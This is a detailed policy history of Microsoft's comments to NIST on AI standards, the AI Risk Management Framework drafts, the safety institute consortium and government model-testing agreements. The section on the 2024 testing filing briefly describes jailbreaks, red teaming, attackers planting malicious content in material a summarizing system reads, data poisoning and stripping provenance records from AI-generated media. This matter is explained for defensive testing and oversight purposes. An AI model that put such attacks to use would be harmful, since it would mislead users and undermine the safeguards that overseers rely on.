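# Microsoft's engagement with NIST and the US AI Safety Institute Consortium

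## What NIST does on AI, and how a company takes part

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a science agency within the US Department of Commerce. Its laboratories work on measurement in fields from timekeeping to computer security, and it also writes guidance on artificial intelligence (AI). Its best-known AI guidance is the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), a voluntary guide to finding and reducing the harms an AI system may cause. NIST is not a regulator, so it cannot license an AI system, order a company to test one, or fine a company that ignores its advice. Microsoft has commented on NIST's AI work since 2019. It joined the agency's AI consortium in 2024, and in May 2026 it signed an agreement that lets government specialists test its most advanced AI models.

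Voluntary guidance matters to a company like Microsoft because customers can write it into contracts and legislatures can write it into statutes. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, protects a company from liability for a violation it finds through internal review if the company substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile (a supplement to the AI RMF) or another recognized framework.

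International standards are a slower route to the same end. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* describes "zero drafts", early versions of standards that NIST prepares with outside parties and then submits to the private-sector bodies that write the final text. Under a 1998 circular from the White House budget office, federal agencies must use standards from such bodies instead of government-only ones, unless that would be unlawful or impractical. Companies also use NIST's terms in their internal rules. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* sorts the company's risk work under the AI RMF's four headings: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage.

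### The bodies and documents in order

The names have changed often enough that a short chronology helps.

- January 2023: NIST published version 1.0 of the AI RMF.
- November 2023: The US AI Safety Institute (AISI) opened at NIST to test AI models and write guidance on their safety. It was part of NIST's response to an executive order by President Biden, according to ANSI's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024), a notice from the private body that coordinates American standards work.
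- November 2023: NIST also announced the AI Safety Institute Consortium (AISIC), a group of companies, universities and nonprofits that do research with the agency. Its work started in January 2024.
- June 2025: Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which stayed inside NIST, as NIST (2025) told its advisers.
- May 2026: The consortium became the NIST AI Consortium, with what NIST called an expanded scope.
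- Fall 2026: CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST now writes "SI" in many places where it used to write "AI".

Microsoft's testing agreement dates from May 2026, so the documents about it use the name CAISI.

The center is less secure than this list may suggest, because Commerce secretaries have set its tasks and name, and Congress had not put it into law when the House Science Committee advanced a bill to do so in June 2026 (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). Its powers are also modest. The 2025 task list, which SSTI, a nonprofit that follows science policy, reproduced, refers to "voluntary standards" and "voluntary agreements" with developers.

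### Three ways to take part

The easiest way for a company to take part is to send NIST written comments, which commits it to nothing further. NIST often opens a subject with a request for information (RFI), a public call for comments before it drafts guidance, and it may ask again once a draft exists. This is also the most open channel, because NIST posts the comments on its website, including signatures. Some calls come with a form. In 2019, NIST used one to ask commenters on a draft plan to cite line numbers, give a rationale and propose specific replacement text. Anyone can compare that draft with the final plan to look for a company's wording. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) is a current example. It invites comments until February 22, 2027 on a draft about measuring "uplift", the help that a model gives a user beyond what that person already knows.

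To join the consortium, an organization signs a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a contract under which a federal agency and an outside party do research together. Each member contributes expertise, products, data or models, and its agreement must name every employee who takes part, even informally. NIST also restricts what members may say about the consortium in public. It gives them a set paragraph to use, which includes a statement that NIST endorses no product, and a member that plans an opinion piece must send NIST the draft first. Outsiders can learn which organizations belong and what the working groups are for, but much less about what any one company argued in meetings.

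A company can also have its own CRADA. Scale AI, which builds tests and evaluation tools for AI systems, announced one with the institute in February 2025, and the first benchmark from it appeared in October 2026, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The benchmark, DualChem, has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale tested roughly 30 advanced models on it and published overall results, with accuracy of about 50% in general and about 67% for the best models. The company keeps the test data private so that models cannot learn the answers in training. Max Fenkell, its head of policy, said that the government had chosen chemistry as the subject, but he would not give details of other work with the center.

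The third channel, a bilateral testing agreement, involves the largest commitment from a company. The first two such agreements came in August 2024, with the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI, and NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* described them as memoranda of understanding. They set up a framework for the institute to receive major new models before and after public release. TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* notes that a company faces no penalty for breaking such a memorandum, whereas it would for breaking a state law.

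Microsoft's agreement with CAISI is also a memorandum of understanding. NIST announced it on May 5, 2026, in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, along with agreements with Google DeepMind and xAI. Developers often give the center versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, so a participant is trusting the government with a version it would not sell. The public sees very little of this testing. NIST said the center had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some of them on models still unreleased, but did not list them.

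### Who speaks for Microsoft

Jason Matusow, general manager of Microsoft's Corporate Standards Group, signed the company's 2019 response on AI standards. Natasha Crampton, vice president and chief responsible AI officer, signed its February 2, 2024 filing on AI testing and safety guidance. In that filing, Microsoft (2024) also said it had committed to implementing the AI RMF.

Crampton leads the Office of Responsible AI, which sets the company's internal rules for AI. The office also contributes to debate over new laws, norms and standards, according to her speaker biography, UN Global Compact's *Natasha Crampton*. Amanda Craig Deckard, a senior director, runs the office's global public policy team, according to Microsoft's *Amanda Craig Deckard*. Crampton still had the same job title in September 2026, when she wrote for the company's policy blog, as Microsoft's *Responsible AI* shows.

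Before she set up the office, Crampton was lead counsel to the Aether Committee, an internal group that advises Microsoft's leadership on AI ethics. The office itself began in Corporate, External and Legal Affairs (CELA), the department that handles Microsoft's legal work and its dealings with governments. Brad Smith, the company's vice chair and president, is the visible link between the office and CELA today. His responsibilities have long included CELA, and he and Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, lead the Responsible AI Council, which meets quarterly to oversee the program.

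Trade associations also file comments, and the most relevant here are the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) and BSA (the Software Alliance). Microsoft helped found BSA in 1988 and has appeared on ITI's published list of members. When NIST asked for advice on the AI RMF in September 2021, ITI (2021) urged it to decide whether it was building a framework for trustworthiness or one for risk, and to acknowledge that some AI risks can't be measured well. Readers can't tell from a joint filing which member wanted which sentence, so it is weak evidence of Microsoft's own views, and the company's own letters are better evidence.

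### Microsoft's opening position in 2019

In February 2019, President Trump signed an executive order on American leadership in AI that gave NIST several duties. NIST issued a request for information on technical standards on May 1, and Microsoft responded on June 7 with the first of those letters on AI standards, an 18-page document on who should do what.

Microsoft argued that elected government should decide what is acceptable, and that engineers should build to norms set by lawmakers and the public rather than define those norms themselves. It asked the United States to reinforce its commitment to principles for AI, starting with those that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, had adopted the month before. It did not ask for new legislation, and held that existing law could deal with most uses of AI. A lender that uses an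 AI model, for example, remains subject to the laws against predatory home loans. Microsoft wanted new guidance only where the use of AI raised a concern that existing law did not cover.

Microsoft wanted NIST to gather experts from government, universities and industry and find the gaps in existing standards work, in areas such as privacy, fairness and data quality. It suggested that NIST consider providing reference data sets that others could use to check a model for bias or unreliability, and that it help federal agencies use AI in public services. But it said NIST "should avoid becoming a standards-setting organization" when trying to fill the gaps in standards work.

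That job belonged to international bodies, above all to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the AI subcommittee of a joint committee of the two main international standards organizations. At the time, 26 countries were taking part in its work. Microsoft proposed that the United States adopt the subcommittee's foundational standards as American National Standards and use them as the baseline for federal AI policy, including any regulation of the US market.

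Microsoft's main argument was about trade. It wrote that conflicting national standards would disrupt growth and that US policy already favored international standards, both in the budget office's 1998 circular and under World Trade Organization rules. These commitments are real and support its case. Microsoft also asserted, without giving figures, that countries where governments impose standards from above have tended to become less competitive. It would itself benefit from international standards, since a company that sells the same software in many countries would rather meet one standard than several.

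Under Microsoft's proposals, industry would supply much of the expertise and keep considerable freedom. The company called for bottom-up standards developed in an open process. It thought it was too early to put significant resources into sector-specific standards, and it opposed rigid requirements to use particular fairness tools or metrics. It also thought open-source software could often replace a formal standard when the only aim was to make systems work together.

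In its 2019 letter, Microsoft called risk management the core of trustworthy AI and said that it should cover harm to users and society as well as to the organization itself. It also said that any new risk-management standard based on controls (specific measures that an organization must have in place) should be developed by an international body and "not as a standalone NIST activity". Less than four years later, NIST published its own AI RMF, and Microsoft committed to implementing it. The two positions are compatible on a close reading, because the AI RMF is a voluntary framework without a fixed list of required controls, and the letter had praised NIST's earlier Cybersecurity Framework, which is also voluntary. Still, Microsoft had hoped that this work would be centered outside NIST, and much of the work on AI risk ended up at NIST.

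NIST turned the responses into a draft plan for federal work on AI standards and published the final version in August 2019. Microsoft's *Comment Template for Draft Plan for Federal Engagement in Developing Technical Standards* (2019) contains the 16 comments the company sent on the draft. In several, Microsoft asked NIST to recognize existing work. It argued that standards for cybersecurity, privacy and IT governance also apply to AI, and that being relevant to AI does not by itself create a need for a new standard. In others, it said that specialists in law and ethics should handle legal and ethical questions, because engineering standards can over-reach into them, and that the government could take part in open-source projects but industry should lead most of them.

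The first comment is slightly at odds with the June letter. Microsoft objected that the draft seemed to treat "standards" as meaning only ISO/IEC standards, and asked NIST to add that many kinds of industry organization also produce them by consensus. In June it had steered NIST towards ISO/IEC on almost every point. Microsoft seems to have preferred ISO/IEC for basic concepts and risk management, with room for less formal industry groups elsewhere, and it did not want NIST to write the standards in either case.

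Microsoft was also wary of writing fixed metrics and thresholds into standards. It commented that if AI changes quickly, the right metrics and thresholds will change too, and that a standard that freezes them could hold back American companies. It still asked the government to help develop metrics for attributes that can be quantified, which it thought were few, and to consider promoting benchmark data sets, for instance for facial recognition.

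## What Microsoft asked for in the AI Risk Management Framework, and what NIST adopted

The AI RMF has two parts. The first explains AI risk and lists the qualities of a trustworthy system. The second, the Core, sets out the outcomes an organization should achieve, which NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) groups under four functions.

- Govern covers the organization as a whole: its policies, its training, and who answers for what.
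- Map means working out what a particular AI system is for, who will use it and whom it may affect. At the end of it an organization should know enough to decide whether to go ahead at all.
- Measure means testing the system, before release and regularly afterwards, for qualities such as accuracy, safety and bias.
- Manage means deciding what to do about the risks, and committing people and money to doing it.

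Each function has categories, which are divided into numbered subcategories. A subcategory describes a result and mostly leaves the method open. Under Govern 1.1, for example, an organization understands, manages and documents its legal obligations concerning AI. NIST does not intend the subcategories as a checklist, and an organization may choose only the ones it wants.

Microsoft wrote to NIST about the framework in September 2021, before there was a draft, and commented on the initial draft in April 2022 and the second draft in September 2022. NIST published version 1.0 in January 2023.

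### The 2021 case for outcomes and shared duties

Microsoft (2021) supported a voluntary framework that would name outcomes and describe ways of reaching them. It argued that a detailed rule, such as one on what a training data set must contain, would probably be ineffective and soon obsolete as the technology and the methods of reducing risk changed. Microsoft also said that some of these methods were more developed than others. Engineers had made real progress on measuring whether a computer vision system works equally well for different people, but much of the work on systems that reinforce stereotypes was still research. Microsoft accepted that flexibility has a drawback, because organizations new to the subject need practical guidance. It wanted NIST to concentrate on the riskiest uses, such as those that affect people's legal rights or their access to healthcare and education.

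NIST had already proposed a voluntary, outcome-focused framework when it asked for comments, and Microsoft agreed with that proposal. Microsoft can therefore take little credit for the AI RMF's voluntary form.

Microsoft argued its own case more fully on who is responsible for what. It distinguished the developer, which builds an AI system, from the deployer, which puts it to a particular use. In its example, a restaurant could use Microsoft's text analytics service to find positive customer reviews, where a mistake would do little harm. The restaurant could also use the same service to search CVs for keywords to help shortlist job applicants. A mistake there could keep someone from getting a job, and Microsoft may never learn that the service is being used this way.

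Microsoft concluded that the deployer is best placed to find and reduce the risks of its own use of an AI system, while the developer should explain what the system can and cannot do. The deployer's decisions matter even more if it fine-tunes the model, which means training the model further on the deployer's own data.

This is a fair description of how companies sell general-purpose AI services. It also suits the sellers, since it leaves final responsibility with the buyer. A restaurant is poorly equipped to test a language system for bias against some applicants, and a developer could do much of that testing once for all its customers. Microsoft's position later became more balanced. In September 2022 it told NIST that developers and deployers should both test a system and map its effects on people.

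NIST adopted part of this. Version 1.0 of the framework lists clear information for deployers, and responsible decisions by them, among the things that make AI safer. But NIST did not specify which outcomes in the Core are the responsibility of developers and which are the responsibility of deployers, although Microsoft had asked for that kind of guidance in both of its 2022 filings.

### From the initial draft to the second

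NIST published its initial draft of the framework on March 17, 2022, and Microsoft responded on April 29 with its comments, *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022). The second draft, published on August 18, includes several of Microsoft's suggestions, some almost word for word.

The largest change was to the list of qualities that make an AI system trustworthy. The initial draft, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), listed twelve in three classes. Accuracy, reliability, robustness and resilience were "technical characteristics", which designers and developers control directly. Explainability, interpretability, privacy, safety and the management of bias were "socio-technical characteristics". Fairness, accountability and transparency were "guiding principles". NIST (2021) had proposed an earlier form of this scheme the previous October.

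Microsoft asked for a single list instead of separate classes because it feared that an organization would decide that only the technical risks, or only the social ones, were its concern. Its main example was accuracy. In many settings an AI system gives advice and a person makes the decision, so their combined accuracy is what matters. That depends partly on the deployer, which chooses how the system is used and trains the staff.

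NIST dropped the three classes in the second draft of its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022). The draft describes a trustworthy system as valid and reliable, safe, fair with bias managed, secure and resilient, accountable and transparent, explainable and interpretable, and privacy-enhanced. NIST also put fairness and bias under one heading, as Microsoft had suggested, and wrote that measures of accuracy should cover people and AI working together.

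Smaller changes follow Microsoft's comments even more closely.

| Subject | NIST, March 2022 | Microsoft, April 2022 | NIST, August 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security and resilience | One quality: a model that withstands attack is "resilient or secure" | "Related but distinct": resilience is recovery after an attack, and security also includes avoiding one | "Related but distinct", with nearly the same explanation |
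| Data poisoning (corrupting the data a model learns from) | Not among the security concerns | Request to add it | Among the security concerns |
| Unequal failures | No equivalent remark | "certain types of failures can cause greater harm" | The same eight words |
| Reliability | Consistent results | Overall correctness in expected use, over the system's lifetime | Nearly the same sentence as Microsoft's |

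The change to reliability was substantive. Under the March definition, a model that gives the same wrong answer every time could count as reliable. Microsoft objected that a reliable system has to be accurate as well as consistent, and NIST's new text made correctness the goal.

The strangest match is in the definition of safety. Microsoft wrote that AI systems should not, under defined conditions, "cause physical or psychological harm". The second draft uses the same words, but in a quotation that NIST credited to an ISO/IEC technical specification. Amazon Web Services pointed out in its comments that the ISO/IEC definition did not contain those words. The simplest explanation is that a drafter at NIST joined Microsoft's sentence to the official definition and put quotation marks around both. If so, this is the best sign in the drafts that NIST was working directly from Microsoft's comments.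 NIST corrected the quotation in version 1.0, which removed psychological harm from its definition of safety.

Microsoft wanted to merge explainability and interpretability into one characteristic because people use the words interchangeably. NIST placed them under one heading but kept separate definitions. In version 1.0, NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) also distinguishes both from transparency: transparency concerns what happened in a system, explainability concerns how the system reached a decision, and interpretability concerns why it reached that decision and what the decision means to the user.

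### From the second draft to version 1.0

By September 2022, Microsoft was focusing less on definitions and more on how organizations run their AI programs. Microsoft (2022) proposed exact wording for three subcategories of the Govern function. NIST adopted one proposal in full, adapted another and left out the third.

The Microsoft proposal that NIST adopted concerned Govern 2.3, which covers senior executives. In the second draft, executive leadership "considers" decisions about AI risk to be its responsibility. Microsoft proposed that it "takes responsibility" for them, a small change that makes the sentence describe what executives do rather than what they think. The sentence in version 1.0 is identical to Microsoft's.

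NIST adapted Microsoft's proposal that organizations inventory their AI systems, a subject for which the second draft had no subcategory. Microsoft suggested a mechanism to inventory "relevant" systems and ensure oversight of those in high-risk settings. It added that a complete inventory might be neither feasible nor necessary, for example where AI is part of ordinary software such as an email spam filter. In version 1.0, Govern 1.6 calls for mechanisms to inventory AI systems, with resources that match the organization's risk priorities. NIST left out the part about high-risk oversight, but the clause on resources gives organizations some of the latitude that Microsoft wanted.

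### Requests that NIST refused or met only in part

NIST left out Microsoft's proposal for impact assessments. An impact assessment is a documented review, done before release, of whom an AI system may affect and how. Microsoft had recommended them in all three filings, and it told NIST in 2021 that its own teams carried one out for each system. NIST's second draft referred to them as a way to understand possible harm in a specific context. Microsoft then asked for a new Govern subcategory under which an organization would complete an assessment for relevant systems, recording the risks it had mapped and what it had done about them. It also offered its own template and guide as a model.

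Version 1.0 has no subcategory on impact assessments in Govern, although it covers much of the same ground in other subcategories. Under Map 5.1 an organization documents how likely and how large each impact is, and under Govern 4.2 its teams document risks and possible impacts and communicate about the impacts more widely. An organization could do all of this without producing an impact assessment. NIST may have refused the request because an impact assessment is a method and NIST was trying to describe outcomes, as Microsoft itself had argued for in 2021. The subcategory would have required little extra work from Microsoft, which already did impact assessments.

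Microsoft also asked NIST in April 2022 to rename the Map function "Identify". NIST's cybersecurity and privacy frameworks both have an Identify function, and Microsoft thought a common structure would help companies use the three frameworks together. NIST kept "Map". In the same filing, Microsoft recommended that boards of directors oversee AI, particularly in larger organizations. NIST named boards among the responsible parties in an appendix to the second draft, but none of the Govern subcategories in version 1.0 mentions them.

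Microsoft wanted firmer text on high-risk uses than NIST adopted. It asked NIST to state clearly that uses that may cause serious harm are high-risk and need robust safeguards, and to help organizations find the minimum standard for each situation. In the second draft, NIST declined to prescribe how much risk is acceptable and left this largely to organizations, within the law. It did write that if severe harm is already occurring or catastrophic risks are present, development and deployment should stop until the risk has been reduced enough.

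### How much the matching words prove

The matches show that NIST's text moved towards Microsoft's, but they don't prove that Microsoft caused the change, because other organizations commented on the same passages and NIST had its own ideas.

BSA, which Microsoft helped found, had also asked NIST to strengthen the subcategory on executive responsibility in the initial draft. BSA wanted executives to have a role in approving governance policies and in deciding whether to go ahead with a high-risk system. NIST put neither idea into Govern 2.3 and used Microsoft's sentence instead.

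The inventory is harder to attribute. Neither Amazon nor the trade group ITI asked for one in its comments on the second draft. ITI came close by asking for a place in Govern to decide which systems the framework covers, arguing that including all of them would be a burden. Other commenters may also have proposed an inventory.

A reviewer at Avanade, a consultancy founded by Accenture and Microsoft, also asked NIST to distinguish security from resilience, in comments on a copy of the initial draft. The reviewer defined the terms differently, however, and NIST's definitions are close to Microsoft's. Because Microsoft co-founded Avanade, the request is also weak evidence of independent support for the distinction.

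Several of Microsoft's requests were common to the industry, so they can't be credited to Microsoft alone. ITI also asked for closer alignment with international standards, a roadmap for future work, and an explanation of how the AI RMF fits with NIST's other frameworks.

Version 1.0 also includes language suggested by other organizations. Amazon proposed a sentence about balancing the characteristics of trustworthy AI according to how people use the system, and NIST included a very similar one. NIST also adopted ITI's suggestion to encourage developers to try different transparency tools. Amazon thought a passage about AI spreading bias at a speed and scale far beyond traditional discrimination was alarmist and wanted it removed. NIST replaced it with a milder version, in which AI can "potentially increase the speed and scale of biases".

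NIST's drafters, then, seem to have often borrowed good or convenient wording from the comments. This makes it more likely that they borrowed from Microsoft, but less likely that Microsoft had any special standing. Industry also did not always get what it asked for. ITI had asked since the concept paper of December 2021 for a separate "Respond" function to deal with incidents, and NIST never added it.

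The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) filed comments on the same day as Microsoft, September 29, 2022, and asked for deeper changes. ACLU's *Call for Comments AI Risk Management Framework* (2022) objected that NIST gave communities affected by AI only a "consultative" role, and asked NIST to treat them as key decision-makers. The ACLU wanted people to be able to contest decisions and to opt out of evaluation by an algorithm without penalty. It also asked for fuller guidance on whether to build an AI system at all, including alternatives that do not use AI.

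NIST moved slightly the other way on the role of affected communities. In the second draft, Measure 1.3 had organizations consult affected communities in support of their assessments. In version 1.0 they do so "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance", which lets the organization decide when consultation is necessary. Govern 3.1 had called for a diverse team with both internal and external members, but the final text no longer mentions external ones. NIST kept a subcategory on collecting and using feedback from outside the team that built or deployed a system.

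The ACLU asked NIST to give the right to contest decisions as much weight as explainability. The request had some support from Microsoft, which had written in April 2022 that people should receive meaningful information about an AI-informed decision with legal or similarly significant effects, and be able to contest it. The second draft already included "appeal and override" in the plans for monitoring a system after release, but NIST did not add the right to contest decisions to the list of trustworthy characteristics.

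Microsoft and the ACLU probably got different results partly because they made different kinds of requests. Microsoft offered replacement sentences that fit the structure NIST had already chosen, while the ACLU questioned who should hold power over AI development, which line edits could not settle.

The ACLU also asked NIST to acknowledge that organizations seeking profit have incentives that compete with the public's, and warned that the framework might rely too heavily on technical solutions. NIST generally answered such concerns by pointing to its process, which it described in both drafts as open, transparent and consensus-driven, with a chance for all stakeholders to contribute. That is a reasonable defense against a charge of favoritism, but it does less to answer the ACLU, because a company with a large AI policy staff and an existing compliance program can make much more use of an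 open call for comments than the people its systems affect can.

### Microsoft's commitment, and the revision of the framework

In July 2023, six months after version 1.0 appeared, Microsoft committed to implementing the AI RMF, and its 2026 transparency report follows the framework's four functions. Outsiders will find it hard to judge whether Microsoft has fully kept this commitment, because an organization can follow the framework while choosing among its subcategories. NIST also warned in the initial draft against using the framework to certify AI systems. Microsoft was already doing several of the things it committed to. In 2021, it had told NIST about its internal AI standard, impact assessments and special review of sensitive uses.

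NIST is now revising the framework, according to a notice posted with version 1.0. It had always planned to update the framework as technology, standards and experience changed, but it has also faced political pressure. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. The instruction applies most directly to Govern 3, which covers workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility. It does not concern the subcategories on executive responsibility and inventories, the two where Microsoft's requests are easiest to trace.

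## The 2024 response on testing AI, and membership of the consortium

On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that gave NIST new work on AI, including guidance on labelling AI-generated media, testing for dangerous capabilities, and red teaming (probing an AI system as an attacker or careless user would, to find unknown failures). NIST asked the public for advice, and Microsoft replied on February 2, 2024 with 25 pages and 27 recommendations. The consortium launched six days later. Microsoft already expected to take part when it replied, and it suggested several of its proposals as work for the consortium, so the filing also indicates what the company wanted from membership.

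### Why Microsoft doubted the existing tests

Microsoft argued that there was no widely accepted way to prove that an AI test measures what it is supposed to measure. The argument applied to "measurement instruments" in general, a term that covers benchmarks, metrics, test data and surveys. A benchmark (a standard set of test questions) can give a misleading score if its questions are biased, and it can become uninformative if they leak into a model's training data, because the model may then have memorized the answers. Public metrics existed for many of the properties NIST had asked about, but Microsoft said no one had proved them valid.

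The company often used its own tests instead. For Bing Chat, its AI search assistant, it measured harmful content, answers with no basis in the source material, and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). It reran the tests whenever the product or its safeguards changed. Microsoft found these tailored tests more useful and valid than adapted public ones. But if there is no accepted way to prove that a test is valid, Microsoft's internal tests have the same weakness, and outsiders are less likely to notice it. Microsoft's advice to trust results only as far as the evidence for a test allows also applies to its own results.

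Most public tests were also designed for models rather than the systems customers use. A system is a model together with the software around it, such as the interface, the filters and the data it can reach. Microsoft gave the example of two systems that write summaries, one from tables of sales and customer data and the other from e-mail. In either system, an attacker could plant malicious content in the source material, or the system could mishandle a request about a restricted topic. But no single test input would work for both, and a tester who used one system's questions on the other would mostly get error messages.

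The standard for a good result also depends on the use. A tool that answers questions should keep to its sources, but a tool for writing fiction can invent things. A hospital transcription system would ideally make no mistakes, but one that makes fewer than people do may already be an improvement.

The summarizing example is good evidence against one universal test set but weaker evidence against shared methods, because testers could agree on how to plant a malicious instruction and count failures, then adapt the details to each system. Microsoft itself thought more standardized software interfaces might make testing tools easier to reuse.

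Microsoft also expected tests to go out of date as AI and the science of measurement changed. It had made a similar argument in 2019, when it opposed freezing metrics in standards. This view is convenient for a company that regulators might hold to a test score, but it is also largely right, since a pass mark on an invalid test would give the public little protection. Tests before release can cover rare cases that users may never try, while tests during live use can catch problems that develop over time, such as declining performance. In early 2024 the methods for testing during live use were less mature and mostly limited to spot checks, and companies still had to work out what data testers should be able to see.

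On measurement, Microsoft made these main requests of NIST:

- An ontology, meaning a structured map of the kinds of test, the terms for them and how they relate to each other.
- Criteria for judging whether an instrument is valid and reliable. NIST would coordinate with other countries' AI safety institutes on this and help to develop an international standard.
- Guidance on building and maintaining instruments, including what information their makers should publish.
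- A catalogue of the capabilities and risks that the government most wants to measure, the projects working on them, and the instruments that meet the criteria for use by federal agencies.

The catalogue would give NIST more authority than Microsoft had seemed to want in 2019, when it warned the agency against becoming a standards-setting organization. An instrument that NIST listed as fit for federal use would have a large advantage over others. Microsoft also had an interest in what went into the catalogue. As an example, it suggested including the AI safety working group at MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops benchmarks, and disclosed in a footnote that it was a member of the group.

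### Red teaming for the riskiest systems

Microsoft told NIST that red teaming does not solve every problem and should not always be required. Red teamers look for unanticipated failures, and they rely more on skill in attacking a system than on large amounts of data. They do not establish how often a failure happens, which takes systematic measurement. Microsoft therefore thought red teaming was most useful for new kinds of systems and for failures with serious consequences.

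Cost was another reason to be selective. In early 2024, Microsoft said a typical exercise led by outside experts cost $25,000 to $75,000, but gave no source or breakdown. That is a trivial sum for Microsoft, but it could be a serious expense for a small company building a simple product on someone else's model. Microsoft expected the economics to change as red teams turned successful attacks into automated tools.

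Microsoft proposed that each organization decide in advance, under the Govern function of the AI RMF, which systems are risky enough to need red teaming, and that NIST publish example criteria. Microsoft said it already required independent red teaming of its own high-risk systems, usually by a team that reports to a different executive from the product's developers. For a low-risk product based on a model that had already been through extensive red teaming, a company might reasonably accept the remaining risk.

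This proposal would have each organization classify its own systems, which is a weakness because a company in a hurry to launch has a reason to call a system low-risk. Example criteria from NIST would make that choice harder to defend, but they would be voluntary, like the rest of the agency's guidance.

Microsoft also asked NIST to create a community inside the consortium where members could share red-teaming practices and tools. The company wanted a recommended format for recording the results of red-teaming exercises, and a NIST report on how well public databases of software vulnerabilities cover flaws in AI systems.

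Microsoft wanted developers and government to test together for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, such as a model that helps someone make a weapon. There had been little progress on measuring these risks, so developers relied more on red teaming. But few people have the necessary knowledge of weapons, which is closely guarded and compartmentalized, and skilled AI red teamers are also rare. Microsoft proposed a partnership to bring the two groups together, so that developers would not have to find "unicorns" with every skill and security clearance or deal with each specialized agency separately. Microsoft acknowledged that NIST could not assign this work to other agencies, but thought NIST could draw attention to the need. The case for joint testing is strong, because the government controls knowledge that companies cannot get just by hiring people.

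A company that tests whether its model can produce images of child sexual abuse risks breaking the law if the model does. Microsoft asked policymakers to explore a safe harbor, or legal protection, for companies that carry out such tests, though NIST has no power to grant one.

### Labels for AI-generated media, and international standards

The executive order also covered synthetic content, for which Microsoft recommended the specification of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group it had co-founded in 2021 with Adobe, the BBC and others. Software that follows the specification attaches a signed record to a file, typically describing how the file was made and whether it has been edited. If the file changes after signing, the record fails a check. Watermarking instead hides a signal in the picture or sound itself, and the signal may survive a screenshot that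 removes the attached record. Microsoft preferred signed records but thought the two methods worked well together, and asked NIST to test them in combination, including against attackers.

Microsoft wrote that tools which read these records produce no false positives or false negatives. This is true only in the sense that the tools accurately display what a record contains. Two pages later, Microsoft acknowledged that someone could strip the record from an AI-generated picture and attach a misleading one. It also conceded that signed records suit chatbot text poorly, because people edit the text and move it between file formats. It asked NIST to support research on methods for text and to study whether the public understands and trusts the labels.

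On standards, Microsoft mostly repeated its 2019 position that NIST should use and contribute to international standards instead of developing national ones. It recommended ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on how an organization manages its AI, as a basis for third-party assessment. It preferred that NIST do early groundwork that others could turn into standards where useful, and did not want every consortium project to end in a standard.

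Microsoft also warned against governments picking "winners and losers" among standards. This is a little awkward, because in the same filing it recommends C2PA at length and calls it the only commercially viable standard of its kind. But Microsoft did not ask NIST to require C2PA, and it formally recommended neutral groundwork on tools that detect AI-generated content or check provenance.

### Joining the consortium

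NIST had already announced the consortium when Microsoft wrote. Its public call for members, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), invited organizations to contribute models, data, products, space for workshops, or expertise in fields from red teaming to economics. Applicants had to describe the role they would play and what they would contribute, and those selected had to sign a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA). The notice mentioned no membership fee. NIST said it would select from complete applications on a first-come, first-served basis. *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023) reports that NIST had received more than 600 letters of interest by January 15, 2024. When the consortium launched on February 8, NIST said it had more than 200 members.

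NIST's first member list includes Microsoft and, as a separate entry, its software-hosting subsidiary GitHub. It also includes several organizations with ties to Microsoft: BSA, ITI, MLCommons and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced AI. Microsoft therefore had several ways to make its views heard, but so did its competitors, since Google, Amazon, Meta and OpenAI were also listed. Other members included universities, the AFL-CIO's technology institute and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, but not the ACLU. The list gives only names, so it does not show what Microsoft offered to contribute or which groups its staff joined.

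NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting* describes the consortium's first in-person meeting, in December 2024. By then the consortium had more than 290 members and worked in five areas: generative AI risk management, synthetic content, evaluations, red teaming, and model safety and security. Members presented a voluntary template for sharing information about how they manage risk, research on how to evaluate chemical and biological misuse, and an assessment of safeguards for models that companies offer as a service. The account does not link any of this work to a particular company, so it also leaves unclear how much Microsoft contributed.

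FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported in 2026 that NIST had not publicly shared records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. This claim is slightly too sweeping, given the account of the December meeting, but the complaint is fair because NIST had promised in its 2023 call that the consortium's work would be "open and transparent".

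### Microsoft's comments on later drafts

NIST published four drafts for comment on April 29, 2024, and Microsoft responded on June 2 to at least two of them, the generative AI profile and a plan for American engagement on AI standards abroad. NIST lists Microsoft among the commenters on both.

These records are evidence that Microsoft took part, but not that it changed the final texts. Autio, Schwartz and colleagues (2024) produced the finished profile, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, for NIST later that year. Microsoft's February response did not prompt the profile, because the executive order had already assigned NIST to produce a generative AI companion to the AI RMF. Like Microsoft, BSA (2024) was cautious about red teaming, and in May it asked NIST to tailor the profile's advice on the practice to specific circumstances.

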